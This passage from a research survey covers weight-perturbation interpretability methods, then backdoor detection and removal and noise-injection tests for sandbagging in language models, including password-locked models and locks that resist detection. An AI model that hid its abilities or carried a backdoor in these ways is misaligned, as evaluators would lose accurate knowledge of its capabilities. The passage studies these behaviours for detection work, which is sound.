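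For the layer 3 MLP in the finished model, A is 0.52 and B is 1.31. At r = 0.1, the first term is 0.0052 nats and the second is 0.00013. At r = 0.4, they are 0.083 and 0.034, so the noise no longer measures curvature alone.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory studies models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, is defined by the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained model's. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ in bits, since each halving of ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, a reduction of λ bits.

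If K rises quadratically in each of d independent directions, λ is d/2. If K = (u + v)², changes to u and v that cancel out leave K unchanged, so λ is ½ even though there are two weights. A direction in which K rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and a direction in which K stays constant adds nothing.

The weight-restricted version varies one component's weights and freezes the rest. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduced it for two-layer transformers, where the heads' coefficients started out similar and then diverged by head type.

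The coefficient depends on the number of constraints but not on their strength. Ji and colleagues give an example in which an output has unit variance and mean s·θ, with θ trained to 1. Then K = ½s²(θ − 1)². Setting θ to zero raises K by ½s², which is 0.005 nats if s = 0.1 and 50 nats if s = 10. Half the Fisher trace is also ½s², so A predicts the ablation effect exactly in this example. λ is ½ for every s, so it doesn't predict the effect at all.

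To estimate λ, researchers sample weight settings near the trained ones, favor those with low loss, and average the damage. For a quadratic K, the estimate is

q = ½ · Σᵢ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of F (the curvatures along perpendicular directions) and τ sets how strongly the sampling favors low loss. When τ is small, q is approximately τr²A and ranks components as A does. When τ is large, every steep direction contributes about ½, so q approximates a count. In Pythia-1B the count kept growing as τ increased, because there was no gap between steep and flat directions. The number of constrained directions therefore depends on where the researcher draws the line.

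### Weight noise as an activation patch

A component affects the rest of the network only through its output. If a change u to its weights changes the output by Δo, adding Δo to the intact component's output gives every later component the same input as the weight change does, so the predictions are identical. Every weight perturbation of a component is therefore equivalent to an activation patch that covers all token positions. Ji and colleagues confirmed this on an MLP and, up to rounding error, on a head. The reverse need not hold, because there may be no single weight change that produces a given patch on all inputs.

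They used the equivalence to find out what the noise disturbs. In a layer 14 head, they patched in only the part of Δo along three directions that encode the answer, and this reproduced 67% of the damage. In the layer 11 MLP, patching along the same three directions reproduced 9%, and patching along all 166 directions with a known role reproduced 23%. Most of that MLP's sensitivity to noise therefore involves something other than its known role in the circuit.

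Ablation fits the same description, because setting a component's output weights to zero removes its output. It is one long step in a single direction, while noise averages over short steps in every direction. To take short steps in the direction of ablation, multiply the output by 1 + g. At g = −1 the component is gone, and for small g

K ≈ ½·g²·F_gg

where F_gg, the gain Fisher, is the curvature along that one direction. A instead sums the curvature over all 2.1 million weights of a head or 33.6 million of an MLP. The two will agree only if components that are sensitive to rescaling also tend to be sensitive to everything else.

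### Agreement in the finished model

Ji and colleagues ranked the 144 components of the final checkpoint by estimated learning coefficient and by damage from zero ablation. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Noise | Synthetic brackets | Brackets in natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to the typical weight in each matrix | 0.64 | 0.16 |
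| Same absolute size for every weight | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The estimates in the first row used a small τ and matched the ranking by Fisher trace almost perfectly (0.997 or higher), so the learning coefficient gave almost no information beyond curvature. An MLP has 16 times as many weights as a head, which raises its trace, but size doesn't explain all the agreement, since the correlation on synthetic brackets was 0.51 among heads alone and 0.80 among MLPs alone.

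The natural-text result rests on only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 synthetic ones, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for natural text. The correlation among heads there was slightly negative, at −0.18. The overall correlation is weak because the damage along the one direction that ablation tests has little to do with the sum over all directions. Shrinking each output by 1% instead of removing it raised the overall correlation only from 0.16 to 0.19, so the size of the ablation step doesn't explain the weakness.

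Changing the noise from relative to absolute raised the natural-text correlation by 0.40. It also changed the overall amount of noise, which could explain some or all of the increase. An absolute-noise map can depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights, as it did in the two-weight network, so its better agreement with ablation here may not carry over to another model.

### Agreement over training

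Ji and colleagues tested whether sensitivity rises when a component starts to matter, which a ranking at one checkpoint can't show. For each component, they correlated changes in A between neighboring checkpoints with changes in ablation damage, adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51.

Most of this agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model. Replacing each component's own ablation damage with the median over all components gave a correlation of 0.50, and replacing it with the damage of another component chosen at random gave 0.26. A component's own damage gave a higher correlation than such substitutes for 82% of components, so some of the agreement is specific to individual components, but A can't reliably identify which component's role is changing.

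The gain Fisher correlated with ablation damage at 0.98 for levels and 0.97 for changes, while its changes correlated at only 0.12 with the median component's damage. High agreement is unsurprising, because the gain Fisher measures curvature in the direction of ablation. But measuring it involved rescaling outputs by 0.25% or less, and the result still tracked the effect of removing them completely. The agreement was somewhat lower for the 26 circuit components, at 0.87 for levels and 0.80 for changes. Adjusting for the gain Fisher reduced the correlation between changes in A and changes in ablation damage to 0.07. Rescaling a component's output is therefore a better gentle substitute for ablation than adding noise to its weights.

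Changes in the large-τ count, which is conceptually closest to the learning coefficient, correlated with ablation at 0.47 for components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for those inside, where the measure was most needed. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained. This is like raising s in the example above, which leaves λ unchanged.

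The choice of units can also determine whether A rises or falls during training. For the MLP of layer 2, A fell from 2.80 to 0.51 in units of the final weights, but rose from 0.13 to 0.51 in units of the weights at each checkpoint.

A component's sensitivity can also change because of training elsewhere in the network. To separate the causes, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models from pairs of successive checkpoints. Each hybrid took the component's own weights, the earlier layers and the rest of the network from either checkpoint. For 33 components, the component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change in A, the earlier layers for 35% and the rest for 44%. Late in training, A rose even though the changes to the component's own weights alone would have lowered it. A sensitivity map of a trained model is therefore poor evidence of which weights training changed to produce a behavior.

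### Redundant heads

The eight heads of layer 0 can stand in for one another. Ji and colleagues removed them singly and together, and measured how far the correct bracket's logit fell relative to that of a wrong closing bracket:

| Training step | Sum of eight single removals | All eight removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | −0.08 | 1.38 |
| 32,000 | 0.08 | 2.80 |
| 64,000 | 0.70 | 2.79 |
| 143,000 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

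At step 32,000 the correct bracket's lead was about 3.55, so the group accounted for most of it, yet the effects of removing its members one at a time summed to almost nothing. By the end of training the lead was about the same, but much of the redundancy had disappeared.

Adding noise to one head at a time misses the redundancy between heads, just as ablating one head at a time does. Changes in the heads' summed Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in their summed single-ablation damage, but at only 0.03 with changes in the damage from ablating them together. Part of this gap arises because the first figure measures damage by KL divergence and the second by the logit lead. When both use the logit lead, the correlations are 0.22 and 0.03, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. Still, the summed traces did not track the damage from joint ablation.

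Another example from the paper shows why. Let F = a + b − ab, with both weights trained to 1. F stays at 1 if either weight drops to zero and falls to 0 only if both do. If u and v are the changes in the two weights, the squared error is u²v². Noise in only one weight therefore causes no error, however large the noise is. Independent noise in both produces an average squared error of r⁴, with no r² term, so even the Fisher matrix of the pair is zero. At r = 0.1 the average squared error is 0.0001, while removing both weights gives a squared error of 1.

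Perturbing the real heads together didn't reveal the redundancy either. In the finished model, the group's estimated learning coefficient was 3.90, about 6% below the sum of the heads' separate estimates, because the joint estimate counts a shared constraint only once, whereas joint ablation did more damage than the single ablations combined. Ji and colleagues also tried a measure of pairwise interactions between components beyond those captured by the Fisher matrix. Its correlation with the non-additive part of the joint ablation effect was about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for control pairs. This result held on new strings, but the correlation is too weak for the measure to replace ablating suspected groups together.

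### How far the weights can move

If noise changes the model's predictions substantially, the result no longer describes the trained model's local sensitivity. Ji and colleagues set explicit limits: a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats, a change in loss of at most 0.1 nats, a change in accuracy of at most two percentage points, and no matrix moved by more than half its typical weight. For noise in one component at a time, they found:

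| Noise level r | Cases in which every random draw stayed within the limits | Median departure from r²A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 98.3% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 88.5% | 0.65% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 9.8% |

Each case is one component at one checkpoint. The weakest noise in the picture-naming study was 1.1 times each weight's size, so that study measured the effects of severe damage. Noise in a whole layer would probably need to be even smaller than the table suggests, since it disturbs nine components at once.

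The usual way to estimate learning coefficients broke these limits in Pythia-1B. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), repeatedly takes a small gradient step, adds noise and pulls the weights back toward their trained values. At the standard settings of a public software library, the median run ended with the weights displaced by three to seven times the size of a typical weight, and no run ended within the limits. With one standard setting, the full model's loss fell from 1.38 to 0.81 because the gradient steps were fine-tuning it on the test strings. The estimated coefficient was then negative in most cases, which is impossible for the true coefficient. Settings from the team's own sweep of the model raised the loss to 10.56, close to the roughly 10.8 expected from guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens.

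A stronger pull doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the weights within the limits required a pull about 7,000 times the standard one, which overwhelmed the gradient and left only Gaussian noise. Ji and colleagues therefore drew Gaussian noise directly and excluded draws outside the limits. They tested only one model, so their result doesn't invalidate SGLD estimates for much smaller networks, but those estimates need the same check.

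### Susceptibilities

Sampling around the trained weights can also link components to kinds of text. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities, which measure how a component would respond if the training data shifted slightly toward a chosen text. No retraining is needed. For a component C and a token y in context x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

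where φ_C is the rise in overall loss when only C's weights vary, ℓ_xy is the loss on that token and L is the overall loss. They then subtract the component's average over all tokens. A negative result means that changes to C that raise the overall loss tend to make this token less likely, which suggests that C helps predict it. A positive result suggests that C works against it.

They computed these values for the 16 heads of a transformer with 3 million weights and extracted the main patterns with principal component analysis. The strongest pattern accounted for 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other, but it was nearly the same for every head and so didn't distinguish them. The second pattern separated five heads from the rest in all four training runs. Earlier work had identified the same five as the induction circuit, which continues sequences that appeared earlier in the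 text. The third pattern singled out five heads, three of which ablation had already linked to closing brackets.

For individual tokens, however, susceptibilities barely correlated with the change in loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. The agreement with ablation is therefore in how the heads group together, not in the individual scores. Finding an unknown circuit this way would be harder, because the second pattern accounted for less than 2% of the variance and the researchers already knew which heads to look for. They acknowledge that the effect of the SGLD settings is poorly understood.

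Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 interpretable clusters, such as exponents in formulas and words that start sentences. Half matched features from a sparse autoencoder, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The method groups text by the response it produces and doesn't rank components by importance. Wang and Murfet provide more direct evidence that the text and the components are connected. When they gave more or less weight to the training tokens in the second pattern, the induction circuit formed earlier or later.

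In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) extended this approach to a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train chat models to give better ones. Their model, based on Gemma 2 9B, tended to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers. They estimated how each of 74,508 training comparisons affected this bias, reweighted the comparisons and trained again. On test questions where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. They had used the benchmark containing these questions to choose the comparison weights, but accuracy on a second benchmark fell by only 1.4 points.

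The change had a side effect on refusals. On prompts that a model should answer, the reward model had chosen the better response 96.3% of the time when that response was also the more elaborate one. After reweighting, this fell to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to a small class of training comparisons in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The reweighting had reduced the influence of long preferred answers, which weakened the model's evidence that refusing can be wrong. The method located the source of a safety-related behavior in the training examples but did not identify which components of the reward model had changed.

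## Behaviors planted on purpose: backdoors and deliberate underperformance

Base models refuse some requests too, so it is hard to tell which of a chat model's refusals come from its safety training. Researchers avoid this difficulty when they plant a behavior themselves, because they know that the model has it and what sets it off. They have used weight perturbation to look for planted backdoors, which make a model misbehave whenever its input contains a secret trigger, and for planted deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, in which a model scores lower on a test than it could.

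### Backdoors in image classifiers

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a small pattern to some of the training images and labeling those images as airplanes, for example. The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but labels any image with the pattern as an airplane.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for backdoors without knowing the trigger. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and used gradients to find the factors that did the most harm on ordinary images:

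max over δ, ξ ∈ [−ε, ε]ⁿ of L((1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

Here L is the classification loss, n is the number of neurons and ε limits how far each factor can be from 1, so with ε = 0.4 every factor is between 0.6 and 1.4. All the weights of a neuron share one factor, so in ResNet-18, a standard image network, the search covers 4,810 neurons instead of 11 million weights.

In a comparison of a clean ResNet-18 with two backdoored ones, the backdoored networks made more errors at the same ε, and most of these errors put images in the attacker's class. The images contained no trigger, and the search used no information about which class the attacker had chosen. The concentration of errors in that class is better evidence of a backdoor than the error rate, because fragility alone would not explain it.

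According to Wu and Wang, backdoor neurons are nearly inactive on ordinary images, but a perturbation can activate them. For example, if a neuron's weighted inputs add up to 2 and its bias is −2.5, the total is −0.5, and the activation function turns negative totals into zero. Raising the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% gives 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3, so the neuron fires as it would if the trigger were present.

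Clean networks also react to these perturbations, though much more weakly. Wu and Wang suspect that some of the sensitive neurons in backdoored networks are unrelated to the backdoor.

### Pruning the sensitive neurons

To remove a backdoor, they give each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 and solve

min over m ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ of [α·L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)]

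The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second favors masks that limit the damage a perturbation can do. The algorithm, called Adversarial Neuron Pruning, alternates between a gradient step for the perturbation and one for the masks. It then deletes the weights of every neuron whose mask is below 0.2, without retraining.

The main tests used 500 clean images, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4. Averaged over six backdoor attacks, the results were:

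| Defense | Accuracy on ordinary images | Triggered images that got the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| Fine-tuning at the higher of two learning rates | 87.0% | 3.0% |
| Pruning the neurons least active on clean images, then fine-tuning | 92.0% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 92.5% | 1.2% |

For five of the six attacks, the trigger worked on fewer than 1% of images after pruning.

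Without the perturbation (α = 1), no mask came close to zero. Pruning more than 5% of the neurons in order of their mask values still disabled the trigger, but accuracy fell sharply. The perturbation therefore helped mainly by separating backdoor neurons from those needed to classify ordinary images.

A stronger perturbation can make backdoor neurons harder to distinguish from other neurons. For a trigger blended faintly into the whole image, Wu and Wang varied the maximum perturbation size, ε, and the number of gradient steps used to find the perturbation. At ε = 0.1, going from one step to ten lowered the trigger's success rate after pruning from 65.2% to 0.9%. At ε = 0.4, the same change raised it from 0.5% to 31.3%, even though the method pruned 296 neurons instead of 233. They attribute this to large perturbations making too many neurons sensitive, so that the backdoor neurons no longer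 stand out. Heavy noise causes the same difficulty in language models, where general damage hides any specific effect.

Chai and Chen later found other limits to pruning in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (2022). In one test with only ten clean images, the perturbed network's errors spread evenly over the classes, and pruning worked much less well. Pruning also did poorly on a small network, where deleting one neuron removes a larger share of what the network has learned. Their alternative method searches for a change to the images that could stand in for the trigger, then learns a separate mask for every weight.

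In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of perturbation to decide whether a network has a backdoor. The results varied a lot between repeated searches, which they attribute to the random starting point. They therefore also masked the activations just before the final layer, which isolates the features that carry the backdoor.

### Backdoors in language models

A backdoor's trigger can be a writing style or sentence structure instead of a fixed word, which leaves no phrase to search for. In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for such backdoors in text classifiers by perturbing the query, key and value matrices of one attention layer. They optimized a change that was small relative to these weights until the model gave a few ordinary texts a chosen wrong label, then tested the altered model on other texts.

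The second step is necessary because this search, unlike Wu and Wang's, targets a particular label, and a flexible network can learn to assign almost any label to a handful of texts. If the model has a backdoor for that label, the change should activate it and affect new texts in much the same way. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure how evenly the new texts shift toward the label, and repeat the search for each pair of true and wrong labels. On average, the resulting score ranked a backdoored model above a clean one more than 95% of the time. It also flagged one of 49 popular models on Hugging Face as probably backdoored. They extended the method to text generators, such as GPT-Neo-1.3B, that an attacker had modified to write toxic text.

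They also prove, for a simplified network with two classes, that a backdoor makes the network more sensitive to changes in its weights. The network should output −1 for the first class and +1 for the second, and the trigger shifts one part of the input by ε/√2 times the length of the class average, where ε is below ¼. No relative weight change of size ε can make the clean network misclassify the first class as the second, but some change of that size makes the backdoored network do so with high confidence.

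A rough calculation suggests why the backdoored network is more sensitive to weight changes. A clean network's response has to differ by 2 between the average inputs of the two classes, so a relative weight change of ε shifts the response by about 2ε, which is less than ½. The backdoored network has to produce the same difference from the trigger alone, which changes the input much less. It therefore needs larger weights, and the same relative change to larger weights has a larger effect. By this reasoning, a blatant trigger would leave less of a trace than a subtle one, because the network would have to amplify it less.

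Neither search recovers the trigger itself. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered triggers without perturbing or even running the model. A statistic computed from the fine-tuned weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. In eight models trained with a penalty to evade the method, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the network, but another token scored highest overall.

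### Noise that raises a score

One test for deliberate underperformance adds random noise to a model's weights and needs no optimization. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) reason that noise should almost never make a model much better at a task if it is already performing as well as it can. If the model is underperforming on purpose, noise may disrupt what suppresses its performance while leaving part of the ability intact, in which case its score will rise.

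They added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the weights and measured the score at each level. Some draws of noise raised the scores of underperforming models, while ordinary models tended to get worse.

The method assumes that suppression is more fragile than ability. How much more fragile it has to be depends on how much the model hides. Suppose that suppression costs the model a fraction g of its correct answers. Noise of size σ reduces the ability by a fraction aσ² and the suppression by a fraction sσ² (random noise has no average effect to first order). As a share of the model's full score, its score is then

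(1 − aσ²)·(1 − g·(1 − sσ²)) ≈ (1 − g) + σ²·[g·s − (1 − g)·a]

so a little noise raises the average score only if s/a is greater than (1 − g)/g. If the model hides 90% of its correct answers, noise helps even when the suppression is several times sturdier than the ability. If it hides half, the suppression has to be the more fragile of the two. If it hides a tenth, the suppression has to weaken more than nine times as fast. A model that holds back only slightly is therefore much harder to catch than one that fails on purpose every time.

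Noise can also raise a model's score when no ability is left. A model that deliberately answers every four-option question wrong scores zero, and noise that completely destroys the model raises its score to about 25%, which is chance level. The rise does show that the model was suppressing correct answers, but this was already clear from a score so far below chance.

### The test in an auditing game

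In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added noise to models that were meant to escape detection. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and a second team tried to identify the underperforming ones. The researchers ran the noise tests after this game, when everyone knew which models underperformed. They tested the two that did, Cedar and Oak, both fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

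Instead of changing every weight independently, they added low-rank noise, the product of two thin random matrices, which reaches only a few directions in each weight matrix. They first checked that this reproduced the earlier result on models that had merely received instructions to underperform. Their measure was the improvement ratio:

ξ = (highest accuracy at any noise level and random seed) / (average accuracy without noise)

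The ratio ξ averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where it wasn't (p = 0.018). The difference between the averages is smaller than the spread within either group (0.116 and 0.076), so the ratio for a single task is weak evidence of whether the model is underperforming on it. Models instructed to underperform had typically reached about 2. Taylor and colleagues judged the method unreliable and hard to calibrate.

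The ratio tends to exceed 1 even if the noise has no effect, because the ratio uses the best score from many runs. If a model gets each of 100 questions right with probability one half, its score varies by about 5 points from run to run, and the best of 30 runs averages about 60, for a ratio of about 1.2. With a true accuracy of 25%, the ratio is about 1.35. A lower starting score therefore inflates the ratio more, whatever the reason the score is low.

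High scores, by contrast, limit how far the ratio can rise. In another of their tests, Cedar scored 0.75 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, and 0.90 with the password, so its ratio can reach 1.33 without the password but only 1.11 with it. Cedar also suppressed only a sixth of its correct answers, so by the formula above, noise could raise the average score only if it weakened the suppression five times as fast as the ability. Part of the contrast with the instructed models may be that they suppressed more of their correct answers.

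The more serious objection is that noise also improved performance where nobody had planted underperformance. Oak scored 0.80 on BIG-Bench Hard with or without the password, while the Llama model it came from scored 0.88. Its makers hadn't meant it to underperform there, so the loss was presumably a side effect of fine-tuning. Noise still raised the score. Across all the tasks, the ratio correlated with how far the model had fallen below the original Llama (r = 0.74), and the trend was similar with and without the password. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, since a low starting score increases both quantities. Taylor and colleagues conclude that noise detects lost performance whether or not anyone intended the loss.

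A directed change to the weights worked far better. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task in every underperforming model. But it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not underperforming on purpose, so it is more useful for removing deliberate underperformance than for proving that it exists.

### When suppression does not break first

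Suppression may be fragile for two reasons. It may depend on a chain of steps, such as noticing a test, working out the right answer and choosing a different one, and disrupting any one step would stop it. Training may also have added it recently, with small weight changes. Both reasons fit with how slight noise can stop a chat model from refusing while it still writes fluently.

Noise doesn't always expose a hidden ability. In *Fuzzing LLMs Sometimes Makes Them Reveal Their Secrets*, Fabien Roger added noise to activations instead of weights. This clearly helped when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was told to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who always makes mistakes, though it helped less when the model reasoned step by step. On a password-locked math model, noise gave no improvement when the model always chose its most likely token, and the best of 100 noise vectors gave only a small improvement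 when it sampled its answers. With the password, noise hardly harmed the model's answers until it became too strong, so the lock survived noise that left the ability mostly intact.

A commenter on the post reports better results from searching for a vector than from drawing one at random. On a locked version of DeepSeek-Math-7B, a vector found this way raised the score on a math benchmark from 3% to 23%. As with harmful fine-tuning and the safety basin, a deliberately chosen change can alter a model's behavior even when random changes do not.

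Another comment suggests that deception fails under noise because it is more complex than honesty. If so, the advantage should shrink as models become more capable. On very hard tasks, noise may destroy the ability long before it destroys the deception, because a long calculation fails if any one step is spoiled, while the rule for holding back may be as simple as giving a wrong answer when there is no password. This is a serious limitation, because evaluators most need to know what a model can do on hard tasks.

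Noise should also fail when the suppression is redundant, because it would have to break several copies at once, and when the suppression and the ability use the same weights. It cannot reveal an ability that training has erased instead of hidden.

### Detecting a behavior and locating it

A rise in score under noise is evidence that something is suppressing a model's performance, but it doesn't show where, because the noise disturbs every layer. *CLIBE* also detects backdoors without locating them. It perturbs an attention layer chosen in advance, and a change there can activate a backdoor whose weights are elsewhere. Adversarial Neuron Pruning identifies particular neurons whose deletion disables the trigger. But the deletion shows only that the backdoor depends on those neurons, and researchers don't know which weights hold a backdoor planted through training images. They could test whether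 a sensitivity map locates a backdoor by training one into a known layer while keeping the others frozen, then checking whether the map points to that layer.

Deliberate underperformance would be especially useful for mapping with noise. When noise in one layer stops a model from refusing, the layer may simply be fragile. Fragility is a less likely explanation for a reliable rise in score, because general damage doesn't make a model better at mathematics. Adding noise to one layer at a time and recording where the score rises would therefore avoid much of the ambiguity in refusal maps. Even then, a layer found this way might detect the password rather than suppress the model's ability.

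Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, did work layer by layer, but on activations. They made three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights answer science questions wrongly under certain conditions, through a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For each layer they computed the average difference v between the residual stream in honest and underperforming runs, scaled to length one. They then set the stream's component along v to its honest average t, at one layer only:

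h → h + (t − h·v)·v

This edit closed at least 70% of the accuracy gap in 28 of 33 models, and the median was 96%. The proposed explanation is that early layers write a signal to underperform and a later layer reads it to determine the answer, so an edit works only between the last write and that read. In one Llama model, editing any single layer from 11 to 19 was enough. In one Qwen model, layers kept writing the signal past the layer where the answer began to form, and no single edit restored full accuracy. The layer that wrote most strongly along v was a good predictor of the best layer to edit (r = 0.84).

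This locates the part of the network the signal passes through, but not the trained weights, because an edit at layer 15 erases the signal whichever earlier weights produced it. In the fine-tuned models, the trained weights were all in the attention blocks. The edit also requires runs in which the model is known to be honest, so it can't be the first step in finding out whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

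The method failed on a fourth kind of lock. Tan and colleagues retrained some password-locked models so that, without the password, every layer in a middle band pushed the whole residual stream away from its original value. Editing one direction at one layer then recovered a median of 5% or less in all three models. The suppression was certainly there, since the researchers had trained it in and the password still lifted it, but it could not be removed at any single layer.

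## Do location scores predict what an edit will do?

Tan and colleagues judged a location by whether an edit there restored the model's accuracy. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they report that locations found with one method hardly predicted where a different kind of edit would work.

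### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Hase and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, such as the country in which a university is located. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The method adds noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, so that the model loses the answer, then copies the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers from the clean run into the noisy one. The score is the fraction of the lost probability that returns:

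T = [p(true answer | noisy, restored) − p(true answer | noisy)] / [p(true answer | clean) − p(true answer | noisy)]

They then edited each fact at nine different layers with ROME, an existing method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP output matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. With p before the edit and p′ after it, success is

R = [p′(false answer) − p(false answer)] / [1 − p(false answer)]

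If editing works best where a fact is stored, edit success (R) should be high where the tracing score (T) is high. At layer 6, which ROME's designers had chosen from average tracing results, the correlation between R and T was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in R, and adding T raised this to 94.8%.

These figures overstate the failure. ROME averaged above 96% success at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance is probably between the last layer and the others, leaving little for tracing scores to explain. The follow-up tests are more convincing. Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact, which is the goal most like removing a refusal. Across these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing scores never explained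 more than another 3.2 percentage points. The scores were most clearly related to edit success when the researchers fine-tuned the model to give the true answer despite the noise, which is nearly what causal tracing does.

Their explanation is that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override information added by another. Suppose layer 4 adds 3 to the score of "Spain" and layer 12 adds nothing to any country. If an edit makes layer 12 add 5 to "Sweden", the answer changes to "Sweden" even though layer 12 never stored the fact. Similarly, Arditi and colleagues added a bias vector to stop Llama-3-8B-Instruct from refusing.

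Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing shows where representations carry a fact, which is a separate question from where to change it. Their result therefore doesn't refute causal tracing, and they don't claim that it does. It does weaken a common way of validating maps, which is to test whether an edit succeeds at the recommended place. If an edit can succeed almost anywhere, its success there is little evidence for the map. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and two fairly small models.

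### When training moves the mechanism

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, give another reason to doubt that a map is a good guide to training. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its answers to science questions. They compared updating all the weights, only the 800 weight matrices picked out by a circuit search, and only 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP. Restricting the updates helped, but choosing the matrices by circuit search worked about as well as choosing them at random.

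Chen and colleagues attribute this to the circuit moving during fine-tuning, especially in attention. Freezing everything outside the old circuit also freezes components the new circuit would have used. When they selected matrices from the circuit that existed after full fine-tuning, performance on both tasks improved substantially. This supports their explanation, but it isn't yet a practical method because it requires doing the full fine-tuning first. Selecting a larger circuit from the original model also beat random selection.

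They argue that localization appears to work in studies of knowledge because MLP circuits move less. Their evidence for this exception is thin. When they trained a model to forget hazardous biology, its error rate was 73.6% with located matrices and 71.6% with random ones. Guessing on four-option questions, the usual format of that test, gives an error rate of 75%, so both versions of the model had forgotten nearly everything the test could detect.

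### Text planted in known weights

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided the problem of flexible edits with two stricter tests. In the first, they planted 156 sentences in known weights. Each sentence defined something that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each one, they randomly selected a small share of a model's MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested whether localization methods could find those neurons.

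The second test used passages that the models had memorized during pretraining, and nobody knows where in the models these are stored. Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that each method selected for a passage, then measured how much the model forgot of that passage and of other memorized passages. They argue that switching neurons off leaves far less freedom to change the model than a gradient-based edit does, so it should make the model forget a passage only if the selected neurons matter for it.

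The table shows the results for Pythia-2.8B. In the planting test, the text was in 1% of the neurons and each method selected 1%. In the deletion test, each method selected 0.5%. The deletion figures show how many percentage points the accuracy of the recalled tokens fell.

| Method | Planted neurons found | Fall on target passage | Fall on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete (learned mask, nearly all on or off) | 34.3% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
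| Slimming (learned mask with intermediate values) | 37.0% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Removing one neuron at a time | 10.6% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Activation times length of output vector | 7.8% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Random | 1.0% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the two tests rank the methods similarly. Learned masks do lead in both, but the order of the other methods is less stable. When they planted text in only 0.1% of this model's neurons, the activation score found 21.6% of those neurons, more than integrated gradients (18.0%) or single removals (16.5%).

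The weak result for single removals is the most relevant to refusal. This method measures the exact effect of switching off each neuron individually, yet switching off its top neurons together did about half as much damage to the target as switching off those from Hard Concrete. Learned masks like Hard Concrete consider many neurons at once, so they can find groups whose members matter little individually. They were also less specific: in GPT2-XL, switching off the neurons for one postal address damaged the model's memory of other addresses, perhaps because related passages share neurons.

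Even a perfect method could score below 100% on the planting test, because training may not have used all the weights available to it. The test also can't evaluate weight patching. Only the planted neurons differ between the altered model and the original, so comparing the two sets of weights would find them all.

### Scoring whole circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, score circuits by how well they work without the rest of the model. For each prompt there is an altered prompt, usually with a different answer. Connections in the proposed circuit keep their normal values, and all others take their values from the altered prompt. If m is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the alternative, the circuit's faithfulness is

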